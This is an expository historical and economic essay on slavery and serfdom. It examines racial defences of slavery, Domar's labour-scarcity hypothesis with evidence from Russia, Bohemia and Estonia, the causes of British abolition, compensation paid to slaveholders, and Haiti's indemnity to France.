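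In a law of 1830, North Carolina's legislators wrote that teaching slaves to read tended to make them dissatisfied and to cause rebellion. They evidently expected slaves to read arguments against slavery, apply them to their own lives and act on them, which takes judgement. This conflicts with Cobb's claim that slaves lacked judgement, even if he accepted that they could learn to read.

### Whether rights depend on ability

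The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham denied that moral claims depend on ability. In a footnote published in 1789, he noted that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a day-old baby, and concluded that moral claims depend on whether a being can suffer. By that standard, a slave's intelligence does not affect whether the law should protect her.

In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Thomas Jefferson suggested that black people were inferior to whites in reason and imagination. Finkelman calls this one of the first racial defences of slavery, although Jefferson, who owned slaves until he died, also condemned slavery in the same book. In 1809 he told the French bishop Henri Grégoire that he hoped to be proved wrong about black people's talents, but that their rights did not depend on their talents. He wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of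 other people's persons or property.

Ability matters for some decisions, which is why courts appoint guardians. But even if Cobb had been right about the abilities of every black person in Georgia, his argument would at most have supported guardianship, with a judge checking the guardian's accounts. It did not justify letting planters keep the cotton their slaves grew.

### Whether doctrine or interest came first

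Virginia's early statutes show that legislators built slavery with hardly any theory of natural inferiority. English law usually gave a child the father's status. In the 1650s Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an enslaved woman and an English planter, won her freedom in a Virginia court, partly because of her father's status and partly because she was a baptised Christian.

In 1662 Virginia's legislature decided that the children of Englishmen and black women would be free or enslaved depending on their mother's status. A planter who fathered a child by his slave therefore owned the child. In 1667 the legislature declared that baptism did not free slaves, and explained that masters would then be more willing to let them become Christians.

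An act of 1705 made slaves of imported servants who had not been Christians in their native country, so they could no longer escape slavery by converting. Another act that year barred black people, Indians and "mulattoes" from public office, and counted anyone with a black great-grandparent as a mulatto. By then the dividing line depended mostly on descent.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery caused racism. He thought planters chose Africans because their labour was cheaper, and that theories of race came later to justify slavery. Some evidence from early Virginia supports this view. Anthony Johnson, an African who had gained his freedom there, acquired land, and in 1655 a county court upheld his claim to a black servant, John Casor. Finkelman likewise thinks the early records show that the first English settlers were far more egalitarian than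 later Americans. He therefore rejects the historian Winthrop Jordan's argument that the settlers were already disposed to see Africans as inferior.

David Eltis raised a more serious difficulty for Williams in *The Rise of African Slavery in the Americas* (2000). He argued that if only cost had mattered, planters would have enslaved European convicts, vagrants and prisoners of war, who lived much closer to the ports. European governments did ship such people to the colonies, but as servants for a fixed term, and their children were free. By the time the plantations grew large, Europeans had evidently stopped thinking of one another as people they could own.

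Profit explains why planters wanted forced labour, but not why they took it only from certain people. Europeans' sense of who belonged with them seems to have come long before the elaborate theory of inferiority. Finkelman explains that slavery needed little defence in a hierarchical British world until the American Revolution made equality the official creed. At first Southern politicians mainly argued that slavery was necessary and cited the example of Greece and Rome. From the 1820s they increasingly claimed that it was good for the slaves.

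The later defenders often had an obvious interest in slavery, or an audience that did. In 1858 the lawyer James Holcombe delivered *Is Slavery Consistent with Natural Law?* (Holcombe) to farmers at the annual exhibition of Virginia's State Agricultural Society. Racial theory also harmed free black Americans, to whom Taney denied citizenship in *Dred Scott*.

### What the doctrine did for those it favoured

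A rule that allowed the enslavement of less able people, applied consistently, would have alarmed many white Southerners. In a private note of the 1850s, Abraham Lincoln observed that if superior intellect gave a man the right to enslave others, a slaveholder could be enslaved by the first cleverer man he met. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh came close to accepting this, arguing that slavery was the best condition for labourers whatever their colour. Republicans quoted him in the North because his view was likely to worry white workers.

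Stephens said that governments that enslaved part of their own race violated the laws of nature, whereas in the Confederacy all white people, rich or poor, were "equal in the eye of the law". Cobb similarly argued that only racial slavery could make white citizens truly equal. Most white Southern families owned no slaves, but the doctrine gave them a rank that they could not lose, however poor or unintelligent they were.

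White Virginians had received more practical benefits too. The 1705 act on servants and slaves forbade masters to whip a white Christian servant naked without a magistrate's order. It gave servants corn and money when their terms ended, and gave men a musket as well. It also ordered parish officers to seize slaves' horses, cattle and hogs and sell the animals to help the parish's poor.

In 1806 Virginia's highest court held that black skin created a presumption of slavery, so a black person who claimed to be free had to prove it. Anyone who claimed to own a person who looked white had to prove that the person was a slave.

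## Labour scarcity and the profit from coercing workers

Virginia's planters wanted forced labour because it was profitable, but in many times and places it has not been. An employer who forces people to work has to guard them, chase those who run away and check that the rest are working. He will accept these costs only if free workers would cost him much more. The best-known economic theory of slavery and serfdom therefore starts from the scarcity of labour.

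### Domar's hypothesis

In 1550, Russian peasants could leave their landlords. A hundred years later they were serfs, bound by law to an estate and its lord. Serfs usually farmed their own plots, so they lost less than slaves did, but they could no longer leave to work elsewhere. The economist Evsey Domar tried to explain this change in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970).

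Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for about half of the sixteenth century, and taxes could not pay for its armies. The government gave its soldiers land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. From 1552 Moscow conquered the Volga valley, and peasants left the old estates for better soil there. The soldiers had land but few people to farm it, and richer landowners lured away those who remained. Over several decades the government took away the peasants' right to move.

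To illustrate Domar's explanation, suppose good empty land is free to anyone, and a peasant on his own plot grows 10 sacks of grain a year and needs 4 to live. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than 10 sacks, and a hired man grows only 10, so the landowner earns nothing. If the government declares that landowners own all the land, this hardly changes, because they will bid against each other for workers until the wage is back near 10. But if the law also forbids the peasant to leave, his landowner can let him keep 4 sacks and take the other 6.

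Now suppose the population has grown until every field is taken. An extra worker adds only 4½ sacks to the harvest, and landless men compete for jobs, so the wage falls to about 4½. Binding a worker to the estate would save the landowner half a sack, which is less than a guard costs. Even without coercion, if his workers grow 7 sacks each on average, he keeps 2½ sacks per worker because he owns the land.

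Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers, and few people lived on rents. Russia had free land and a landowning class, so its peasants were not free. In a crowded country with no free land left, peasants can be free while landowners live without working.

Russians went on counting wealth in people long after land had become scarcer. In early nineteenth-century novels, a landowner's rank depends on how many "souls" (registered male peasants) he owns, and the size of his estate seldom comes up. In Pushkin's *The Captain's Daughter*, an officer's wife is impressed to hear that the hero's father owns three hundred souls.

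Where owners could sell people, the yearly surplus a slave produced determined his price. If a slave yields 6 sacks a year above his keep, buyers will bid up his price until that surplus gives them only the ordinary rate of interest. Domar used this to explain why planters complained that slavery hardly paid. Most of the gain had gone to whoever reared the slave or owned him while prices were rising. The latest buyer earned no more than he would have by lending the money, but he would lose the whole price if the law freed the slave.

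### The Black Death and the second serfdom

The plague that struck Europe in the 1340s killed a large part of the population and left the land intact, so on Domar's reasoning lords everywhere had more to gain from binding their peasants. But serfdom declined in western Europe and had disappeared from most of the region by 1500. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, and in most of eastern central Europe, it survived and became harsher, a development historians call the second serfdom.

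The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that scarcity could not explain why some peasants became free and others did not, because the same shortage of labour had been followed by freedom in western Europe and bondage in the east. He thought the outcome depended on the struggle between lords and peasants. Other historians had already reached the opposite conclusion from Domar's. Michael Postan held that scarcity freed English serfs, because a serf who disliked his lord's terms could now find a vacant farm or a job in a town.

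Domar himself admitted that his hypothesis was of little value for England after the plague. To explain this, he suggested that landowners might have avoided the shortage of workers by raising sheep, which need land but few shepherds. However, legal exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He then suggested that landowners who had lost most of their peasants wanted workers to be free to move, at least for a while, and those who had lost few wanted to stop them.

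### What a serf could get by leaving

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered a way to reconcile what happened in the two halves of Europe. They assume that an employer uses force to worsen a worker's alternatives to working for him. A worker who refuses his terms gets *u* − *g*, where *u* is what she could earn elsewhere and *g* is the harm he can do her before she gets away. The employer pays for *g* in guards, weapons and friendly judges. His gain from making her work depends on *Px* − *u*, where *x* is what she produces and *P* is its price.

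When workers are scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises, which makes forced labour more valuable, as Domar thought. But towns are short of workers too, so workers' alternatives (*u*) improve, as Postan thought. Coercion increases if the price effect is larger and decreases if the effect on alternatives is larger.

Suppose the serf in the earlier example can escape to a town and earn a wage there, but escaping costs him the equivalent of 3 sacks, counting the risk of capture and the belongings he leaves behind. His lord must then leave him at least the town wage minus this cost, and never less than the 4 sacks he needs to live. After the plague each serf has more land and grows 10 sacks instead of 7. In the west the towns are large and their wages rise steeply, while in the east the towns are small but foreign merchants bid up the price of grain by 30%.

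| Value in sacks at the old price | Before the plague | West, after | East, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serf's harvest | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Town wage | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| What he would have after escaping | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| What the lord must leave him | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| What the lord can take | 3 | 2 | 9 |

If guards cost 2 sacks per serf, the western lord no longer profits from serfdom, while the eastern lord's profit has grown from 1 sack to 7.

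The cost of escape is fixed in this example, but in the full model the employer chooses it, and he uses less force when workers have better alternatives. He pays a worker for success, so force saves him most when he wants her to succeed often. If her alternatives improve, each success costs him more, so he settles for less effort and gains less from guards. By the same logic, the most productive employers use the most force. A market in slaves therefore makes slaves worse off, because it moves them to those employers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that coercion lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker even when it raises output. This bears on an old dispute about the American South, where some economists had inferred from the high output of slaves that slavery was efficient.

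Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the eastern column roughly describes what happened. Western Europe was buying eastern grain when the eastern population fell, and eastern cities were few and weak. This is plausible, but a model with two opposing effects can fit either outcome after the event. Testing it across countries would require knowing how prices and serfs' alternatives changed in each, and Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, point out that the records do not survive. Earlier work by Acemoglu and others also found the opposite pattern among European colonists, who were more likely to set up coercive regimes where the native population was dense. The model can fit this too if employers have to pay for guards before they know how many workers they will find, because guards are less likely to stand idle in a crowded country.

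### Bohemian villages in 1757

Klein and colleagues compared villages within Bohemia instead of comparing countries. In 1757 officials of the Habsburg monarchy, which ruled Bohemia, finished a tax register that recorded the land, households and labour duties of nearly every village. Landlords had to report what their serfs owed, and the officials checked the reports on the spot. Serfs owed their lord unpaid labour in 84% of the 11,336 villages the researchers could use. The average village had 13 households and owed 27 days of human work a week, and many serfs also had to bring oxen or horses.

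Lords differed in ways the register does not show, so the researchers allowed for differences between estates. Some villages might also have had more land per household for reasons that separately affected labour duties. For 5,199 villages, the researchers therefore used a register from 1654 to predict land per household in 1757, and relied on the predicted figures. The predictions were fairly good because holdings seldom changed. A serf needed his lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and neither lords nor village communities wanted farms divided.

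Villages with more land per household owed their lords more labour. Where land was scarcest, 10% more land went with about 4% more days of human work. The effect weakened as land became more plentiful and disappeared in the 5% or so of villages with the most. When the researchers counted the work of animals too, 10% more land went with at least 5% more labour in nearly all villages. They think the effect was stronger with animals included because a lord could easily see whether a team of oxen had turned up.

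Klein and Ogilvie are less sure why the effect faded. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of their study, suggested that serfs in the emptiest villages needed nearly all their time to stay alive, so lords could not take more without killing them. The later version instead stresses the cost of supervising serfs who would have gained a lot by working on their own fields.

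The result supports Domar, but it may also reflect Bohemian law, which divided serfs into classes by the size of their holdings. Those with full farms owed the most labour and had to bring animals, while cottagers owed only manual labour. If labour was simply a form of rent, a village with bigger farms would owe more of it, whether or not workers were scarce. The old register does not entirely remove this problem, because a village's founding charter fixed the number and size of its farms, and its first rent-roll settled whether it owed any labour. The effect on the amount of labour was stronger, and it is more convincing because lords could raise that amount later.

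Towns made little difference to forced labour. Only one of six measures of access to towns was clearly related to it, and by that measure serfs nearer to towns owed more. Klein and colleagues do not claim that the towns caused this, but they note that a town gave the lord somewhere to sell his beer and grain, and that its craftsmen tried to suppress competition from serfs. Only 3 to 4% of Bohemians lived in towns of over 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19% of western Europeans. The Bohemian data therefore show how labour scarcity affected serfs with few alternatives, but not whether large towns would have freed them.

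### Estonian manors after three plagues

A plague offers a better test because it changes the number of workers suddenly. Tom Raster's *Contagious coercion* (2023) studies Estonia, where a small German-speaking elite owned most of the land under Swedish and then Russian rule. Registers listed what each serf household owed its lord. Raster measured coercion as the days of labour owed per week for each haken of land (about six hectares). This measure adjusts for farm size, so it avoids the main doubt about the Bohemian result.

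The last of the three plagues, in 1710–12, killed an estimated 57% of the population. Losses on neighbouring manors ranged from no serfs to all of them. Raster found that within a county, soil, roads, population density and earlier labour duties could not predict which manors suffered most, so the deaths were close to random. He then compared manors in the same parish.

The table shows the extra labour on a manor that was hit one standard deviation harder, which is a typical difference between manors. Each figure is Raster's estimate multiplied by the standard deviation in his data.

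| Plague | Manors | Average days a week per haken | Extra days on a harder-hit manor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1601–06 | 99 | 7.1 (in 1638) | 0.2 |
| 1657 | 240 | 24.1 (in 1688) | 0.5 |
| 1710–12, using population change | 460 | 27.5 (in 1732) | 2.2 |
| 1710–12, using recorded deaths | 391 | 26.9 (in 1732) | 5.3 |

In 1732 a household with a quarter of a haken owed about seven days of work a week, shared among its adults. On a harder-hit manor it would have owed between half a day and a day and a quarter more.

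All four estimates are in the direction Domar expected, but they are not equally reliable. Raster has no death records for the two earlier plagues, so he used the change in each manor's population between registers. Serfs who fled a harsh lord would also have reduced the manor's population, and in that case harshness would have caused the scarcity. The estimate from recorded deaths avoids this problem but is so imprecise that the true effect could be near zero or about twice the estimate.

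Plague deaths also do not explain most of the rise in forced labour. The average more than tripled between Raster's 1638 and 1688 samples, which cover different manors, while the difference between hard-hit and less affected manors was half a day. Something that affected all lords must have mattered more.

Estonian serfs had few places to go. The elite controlled the towns and helped one another recover runaways, who were easy to recognise because they spoke a different language. After serfdom was abolished in 1816–19, former serfs could move if they registered with the police. Those who moved went to manors that demanded on average 2.3 fewer days of labour a week per haken, so the law had evidently kept them from leaving when they wanted to.

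### Who had the power to coerce

Labour scarcity gives landowners a motive to bind workers, but they also need someone to enforce the bond. Without compulsion, free land leads to family farms, as it did in the American North. Domar took the enforcer as given. He called any body that could use force a government, even a single great landowner, and conceded that leaving its behaviour unexplained "seriously weakens" his model. Acemoglu and Wolitzky likewise leave the politics of coercion to later work. Jonathan Conning's formal version of the hypothesis, *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, also covers who owns the land to begin with, which is largely a political matter.

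Scarcity can even make coercion harder to organise, because each landowner wants to keep his own peasants and attract his neighbours'. In Russia the great landowners could offer peasants better terms and protection, so they favoured free movement, while soldiers with small estates opposed it. The ban on peasant movement came after Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars around 1600 had weakened the great landowners.

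In Bohemia the state stopped lords from competing for serfs. Each lord gained when the others returned runaways, but could gain more by secretly keeping those who reached him. The crown made returning them a legal duty, and its troops helped put down a general serf uprising in 1680. The crown's interests partly conflicted with the lords', because serfs who spent time working for a lord were less able to pay taxes, but it relied on the lords' offices to collect those taxes and find recruits.

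The Swedish kings who ruled Estonia in the seventeenth century disliked serfdom, which did not exist in Sweden, and planned to abolish it in Estonia. The landowners blocked them, and then Russia conquered the country. A century later the landowners' own assemblies ended serfdom, partly under pressure from revolts, but kept the labour duties for another thirty years or more. Many lords evicted peasants, who now had no right to their farms. The population had recovered from the plague by 1772, so by Domar's reasoning the lords had less need to stop peasants from leaving, though this does not prove that they freed the serfs for that reason.

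### When labour is worth little

Domar showed that slavery can remain profitable even when free people work better, which many had assumed would end it. Suppose a free worker produces 12 sacks and costs 9, while a slave produces 9 and costs 4 to keep. The country loses 3 sacks for each slave, but the owner makes 5 from a slave and would make 3 from a free worker. He will free his slaves only when a free worker's extra output exceeds the extra cost. Better tools may raise a free worker's output, but they can also raise his wage, so progress alone need not end slavery.

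Domar thought that poverty would end slavery more reliably. As the population grows and land runs short, the free wage falls towards what a person needs to survive. At a wage of 4½ sacks, a free worker costs half a sack more than a slave but produces more, so owning slaves becomes pointless. Slaves then become free, Domar wrote, "provided they stay poor".

A worker at that wage still earns his living, and the landowner still needs him for the harvest. If a worker could produce only 3 sacks a year and needed 4 to live on, an owner would lose a sack a year by keeping him, and no employer would pay him enough to survive. Nobody would have a motive to enslave him, but employers would also have no reason to feed him, buy his labour or care whether he stayed. Arendt noticed the same danger when she wrote that masters at least needed their slaves.

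English landlords of the sixteenth century needed workers less than lords had after the Black Death. Many replaced crops with sheep, and Thomas More wrote that the sheep were devouring men. The villagers were legally free by then, and no landlord wanted to tie them to the land, but landlords also had less reason to let them stay. In Georgia in the 1830s, white settlers wanted Cherokee land but had little use for Cherokee workers, and the Cherokee were expelled.

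Landlords offered better terms when they were short of workers. After the Thirty Years War emptied many Bohemian farms, lords offered timber and lower dues to anyone who would take over a farm. In 1684 a farmer called Gottfriedt Vllrich got one more year of reduced rent, on condition that he pay in full once his village had filled up again.

Someone whose labour is worth nothing can still live on rent from land he owns. His income then depends on whether the courts protect his title.

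## Why Britain abolished slavery

Domar expected owners to lose interest in slavery once workers became plentiful and cheap, but workers were scarce in the British sugar colonies when Parliament abolished slavery there in 1833. Trinidad and Guiana still had large areas of good unplanted land, and planters would have paid well for more slaves. British taxpayers then compensated the owners, and British consumers paid more for sugar.

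Historians have offered three main explanations. Eric Williams thought slavery no longer served British capitalism. Seymour Drescher credited a mass campaign by the British public. C. L. R. James and others have stressed the revolts of enslaved people.

### From the first committee to 1838

In 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence for them, much of it from sailors, and William Wilberforce put their case in the House of Commons. They did not campaign against slavery itself at first, hoping that planters who could not replace their slaves would treat them better. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the Lords let the measure lapse. Wilberforce's bill passed in 1807, at the fourteenth attempt, according to King's Collections' *Uprising in Jamaica*.

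From 1823 the government pressed colonial legislatures to improve the treatment of slaves, for example by banning the whipping of women. Most planters resisted. A large revolt broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more middle-class men the vote, and the new Parliament passed the *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* the following summer.

The act declared nearly 800,000 people free from 1 August 1834, but made everyone aged six or over an "apprenticed labourer". Field workers owed their former owners up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week until 1840, and other workers owed them service until 1838. Owners could sell the right to this labour or leave it in their wills, as long as they did not separate families. Apprentices could buy their release at an appraised price, even against the owner's wishes. Younger children were free at once, but if their parents could not support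 them, a magistrate could bind them to the mother's employer until they were 21.

Campaigners in Britain said apprenticeship was slavery under another name. In April 1838 Parliament passed an act, reproduced in *Legislation on the slave trade*, conceding that the apprentices needed more protection. By then the colonial legislatures were giving up the system, and it ended for field workers too that August.

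### Whether slavery had stopped paying

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* that the sugar colonies had been declining since American independence. Their soil was wearing out, their owners were in debt, and they survived only because high duties kept foreign sugar out of Britain. British manufacturers wanted cheap sugar and larger export markets, so they turned against the planters. "Overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation," he wrote, and he explained the 1807 abolition of the slave trade in the same way.

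If Williams was right, Parliament should have acted when the colonies were losing value. Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, tested this with overseas trade figures, which Williams had also used. Exports from the British West Indies to Britain rose sharply in value from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after 1807. On the eve of the 1807 act, Wilberforce also told his constituents that most established planters truly believed abolition would "materially lessen their gains" (quoted in *Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and British Intercolonial Slave Trade*).

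David Ryden defends a narrower version of the decline argument. Part of the boom of the 1790s came from a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, which had been the world's largest sugar exporter. By 1806 Britain had more sugar than it could sell, because Napoleon was closing European ports to its ships. This glut may help explain why the planters lost the vote in 1807 after winning so many earlier ones, but low prices in wartime are not the lasting decline that Williams described.

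His case looks stronger for 1833, when sugar was cheap and many estates were in debt. But the 1807 act had caused some of this trouble, because on most sugar estates more slaves died than were born, and planters could no longer buy Africans to replace them. In a 1988 article in The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis reported that between 1807 and 1834 the slave population fell by about 11% in Jamaica and 25% in the newer sugar colonies. Even so, until emancipation the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together.

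The economic historian David Eltis concluded that opposing slavery cost Britain money for decades. Between 1816 and 1865 the government spent about £12 million on suppressing other countries' slave trades. Eltis remarked that the navy would have done more for national income by protecting slave smugglers off the coast of Texas.

Cutting the duty on foreign sugar would have been an easier way for manufacturers to get cheap sugar, but Parliament did not start to equalise the duties until 1846. Freeing the slaves while the duties stayed in place made sugar more expensive, because many freed people would not work in plantation gangs for the wages on offer.

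### Slavery wealth and British industry

Williams also argued that profits from slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, though he did not say that slavery caused it. *Slavery and British Industrialisation* quotes Barbara Solow's summary of his view, that slavery "played an active role in its pattern and timing".

*Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) tested this by comparing places within Britain. The records of compensation paid after 1833 show who owned slaves and where the owners lived. People in some towns might have bought plantations because those towns were already rich, so the paper used the effect of weather on slave voyages to separate cause from effect. When a slave ship met bad winds, the crossing took longer, water ran short and more captives died of disease. Traders whose ships had such voyages were more likely to leave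 the business. Places whose trading families had been luckier with the wind had more slaveholding wealth in 1833, more cotton mills, more manufacturing workers and fewer farm workers.

In a model of the whole economy based on these results, slavery wealth raised Britain's national income in 1833 by an estimated 3.5% or so, roughly a decade's growth at the time. Capital owners' income rose by 11%, while landowners' income fell slightly. In the places most involved in slavery, total income rose by more than 40%. The national figure is less certain than the local comparisons because it depends on the model's assumptions about how owners invested. Lucky traders may also have invested their profits directly in mills without buying a plantation, but that money came from slavery too.

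This supports a moderate version of Williams's claim about industry, but it is weak evidence for his account of abolition. He described manufacturers turning against planters, but some people were both. Eight of the fifteen founders of a firm that built a large cotton works in Bristol are listed as slaveholders in the compensation records.

### Petitions and reputation

Drescher argues that ordinary Britons forced Parliament to act. He estimated that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the city's first petition against the slave trade. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and signatures in favour of immediate freedom outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. One petition, nearly half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women. Neither the women nor most of the men who signed could vote, and few signatories stood to gain any money.

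Drescher thinks people in British towns had long accepted that slavery existed overseas. Once they refused to tolerate it in England, as in Somerset's case, they began to expect English standards in the colonies too. The French had few petitions against slavery, and their abolitionists never combined steady leadership with mass support.

Petitions alone do not explain when Parliament acted. In 1833 abolition came soon after one of the largest campaigns, but the great petitions of 1788 and 1792 were followed by fifteen years of failure, and there was no comparable campaign just before the act of 1807. Abolitionists prepared the way for that act in 1806 with a ban on supplying slaves to enemy colonies, which they presented as a war measure. Parliament could also ignore petitions, as it did in 1829 when it let Catholics sit in the Commons despite mass petitioning against the change. Davis adds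 that Drescher never explains why abolition won so much more support than dozens of rival reforms.

*Moral Capital* (2006), by Christopher Leslie Brown, better explains why the campaign began when it did. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. During the American war, each side accused the other of hypocrisy for talking about liberty while profiting from slaves. Defeat then made the British worry about their reputation as a free and Christian people, and opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore it. Religious reformers also hoped that leading a popular moral cause would win respect for their other aims. This explains why a campaign started within a few years of the peace of 1783, but not why Parliament waited until 1833 to abolish slavery.

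Eltis suggests a reason why wealthy men gave way to abolition. Earlier in the eighteenth century, respected writers such as the philosopher Francis Hutcheson had recommended enslaving British beggars. Later employers found that wages, and the sugar and cotton goods that wages could buy, got people to work without force. They then came to see forced labour as backward in the colonies too. They were probably wrong about sugar, which planters produced more cheaply with slaves, but even a mistaken belief could have made emancipation look affordable. The idea needs more evidence than Eltis gave.

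### The revolts in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica

In August 1791 slaves rose in the north of Saint-Domingue, a French colony with about half a million slaves, and burned hundreds of plantations. By 1793 British and Spanish troops were attacking the colony, and French officials freed the slaves partly to win them over as soldiers. The government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies in 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, became the leading general, and the British withdrew in 1798.

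In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control. In Guadeloupe his troops restored slavery, which lasted there until 1848. When this news reached Saint-Domingue, black officers serving the French changed sides, and in 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines proclaimed Haiti's independence. Its constitution of 1805 abolished slavery for ever and barred most white people from owning property there.

C. L. R. James, a Trinidadian Marxist who had once taught Williams, told this story in *The Black Jacobins* (1938) as a revolution that the slaves made themselves, and argued that British policy also depended on it. He claimed that the prime minister, William Pitt, first supported abolition to ruin Saint-Domingue, which British ships supplied with slaves, and lost interest once the revolt gave Britain a chance to conquer the colony. Pitt did do less for abolition after Britain invaded in 1793. However, he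 made his most famous speech for it in April 1792, when the revolt was eight months old, so James probably overstated this motive.

The revolution frightened British politicians, and their fear could help either side of the abolition debate. Simon Taylor, a Jamaican planter, worried that merely discussing abolition would encourage slaves to rebel, according to the editorial note to *Simon Taylor to Chaloner Arcedeckne, 6 October 1792*. Abolitionists replied that bringing in more Africans, whom planters thought especially likely to rebel, was the greater danger. Claudius Fergus and other historians have recently returned to this side of the debate, as Petley notes in *Slaveholders and Revolution*.

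The Jamaican revolt had a more direct effect. On 27 December 1831 a fire on the Kensington estate signalled the start of a rising across the west of the island. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968) explains that slaves had heard rumours of emancipation and got their ideas of freedom largely from Christian missions. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned for slaves to refuse to work after Christmas unless they were paid. About 50,000 slaves took part. The rebels killed about 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed around 200 rebels, and the courts ordered the execution of more than 300, including Sharpe.

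White colonists blamed the missionaries for the rebellion and wrecked their chapels. Several missionaries then went to Britain, where William Knibb toured the country and told a parliamentary committee what he had seen. Many of their listeners were Baptists and Methodists who thought of the rebels as members of their own churches. Government ministers also had to consider that slaves who expected freedom might rebel again and that Britain would have to pay for the troops.

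Some officials in the Colonial Office had concluded in 1831 that the planters would never reform slavery, so the rising sped up a change that had already begun. Parliament had left slavery in place after earlier risings in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara, in Guiana, in 1823. Virginia's legislators debated ending slavery after Nat Turner's revolt of August 1831, but decided against it and restricted black people further. Many of these legislators owned slaves, whereas most members of Parliament did not and lived thousands of miles from any plantation.

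| Explanation | When abolition should come | What it fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | When the colonies lose value | The boom before 1807, and the duties that protected planters until 1846 |
| Mass petitioning | Soon after the largest campaigns | The failure of 1792 and success in 1807 |
| Damaged reputation | Soon after the American war | The long delay before emancipation |
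| Revolt | Soon after large risings | The inaction after 1816, and Virginia's decision to keep slavery |

### Paying the owners

Ministers first offered the owners a loan of £15 million, but changed it to a gift of £20 million after the planters' representatives objected. The enslaved received nothing. The gift was about 40% of the government's normal annual spending. It borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015.

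The act required commissioners to divide the money among nineteen colonies in proportion to the number of slaves in each, multiplied by their average price there between 1823 and 1830. This put the total market value at about £45 million, of which owners received a little under half.

| | Slaves | Average price | Total value | Share of the £20 million | Per slave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 311,000 | £45 | £14 million | £6.2 million | £20 |
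| British Guiana | 85,000 | £115 | £9.7 million | £4.3 million | £51 |

Slaves cost more in Guiana because it had plenty of fertile land and few people to work it, so owners there received two and a half times as much for each person freed as owners in Jamaica. Within each colony, the commissioners sorted slaves into classes, and owners received more for a skilled man than for an old woman.

Anyone with a legal interest in a slave could claim compensation, including mortgage lenders and people who had been left an annuity in a will. The act required the commissioners to protect claimants who could not easily protect themselves, such as married women, children and the insane. Owners could appeal to the king's council. The slaves got no money, even if the commissioners found that they had been held illegally. In those cases, the commissioners deducted the person's value from the fund and spent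 it on their own expenses.

Owners argued that they had relied on the law. They said Parliament could not fairly make them bear the whole cost of abolition, because it had encouraged the slave trade for more than a century and had let creditors seize slaves as security. Some abolitionists answered that payment was due to the people whose labour the owners had taken. But many members of Parliament who owned no slaves did own land or government stock, and their fear of a precedent for cancelling legal property without payment helped the slaveholders but not the slaves.

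Compensation also made abolition much easier to pass. The cost to each taxpayer was small, while the owners, who had most to lose, had a reason to accept the act. They could not collect the money until their colony's legislature had passed satisfactory laws to carry out the act. In the United States, Congress paid slaveholders in Washington, D.C., in 1862, but the South lost the Civil War, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbade compensating owners for freed slaves.

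### France's bill to Haiti

In 1825, when Haitians had already taken their freedom, King Charles X of France sent warships to Haiti. He offered to recognise its independence if it paid 150 million francs in five instalments to compensate the former colonists and halved its customs duties on French trade. Slaves had made up much of the value of the colonists' lost estates. President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted because the alternative was a blockade or another invasion.

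The first instalment was several times the government's yearly income. Haiti borrowed 30 million francs from French bankers, who kept 6 million as their fee, so it owed both the indemnity and the loan. France reduced the total indemnity to 90 million francs in 1838. *The New York Times* calculated in 2022 that Haitians had paid about 112 million francs by the time they cleared both debts in the 1880s. Much of this money came from taxes on coffee, which former slaves and their descendants grew.

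The British treasury compensated slave owners, and the freed people contributed several years of unpaid work, whereas in Haiti the freed people paid all the compensation. France could demand the money because Haiti had won on land but had no navy to keep French ships away from its ports. The justice of the owners' claims had little to do with the difference, since French planters had lost their slaves under a French law of 1794.

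### How far enslaved people forced the change

French officials in Saint-Domingue granted slaves freedom in 1793 because they needed black soldiers, and those soldiers kept their freedom when Napoleon tried to regain control. French law also freed the slaves on Guadeloupe, but the French army defeated them and their freedom lasted only eight years.

The British colonies are harder to judge. The Jamaican rebels lost, and the planters still held the island when Parliament voted to free the slaves. Britons with no personal stake in slavery did more than anyone to bring about emancipation, though most of them could not vote. Without their campaign, ministers would probably have responded to the revolt as Virginia's legislators did. But ministers had been asking the planters for improvements since 1823, and might well have gone on doing so for years if the slaves had not revolted.

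The freed people's bargaining power after 1838 depended largely on whether they could get land. In Jamaica many left the plantations, bought or occupied small plots in the hills, and worked for wages only when it suited them. Planters already owned nearly all the land in Barbados, so most freed people there went on cutting cane for their former owners, who could evict them from their houses if they stopped.

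## When landowners who no longer governed or farmed lost their land

The planters of Barbados kept their land after emancipation, and with it much of their power. Landowners elsewhere have lost their land, sometimes without compensation, although they were full legal persons and courts had enforced their titles for generations. One old explanation is that owners risk losing their land once they live off it without doing anything for the people who work it.

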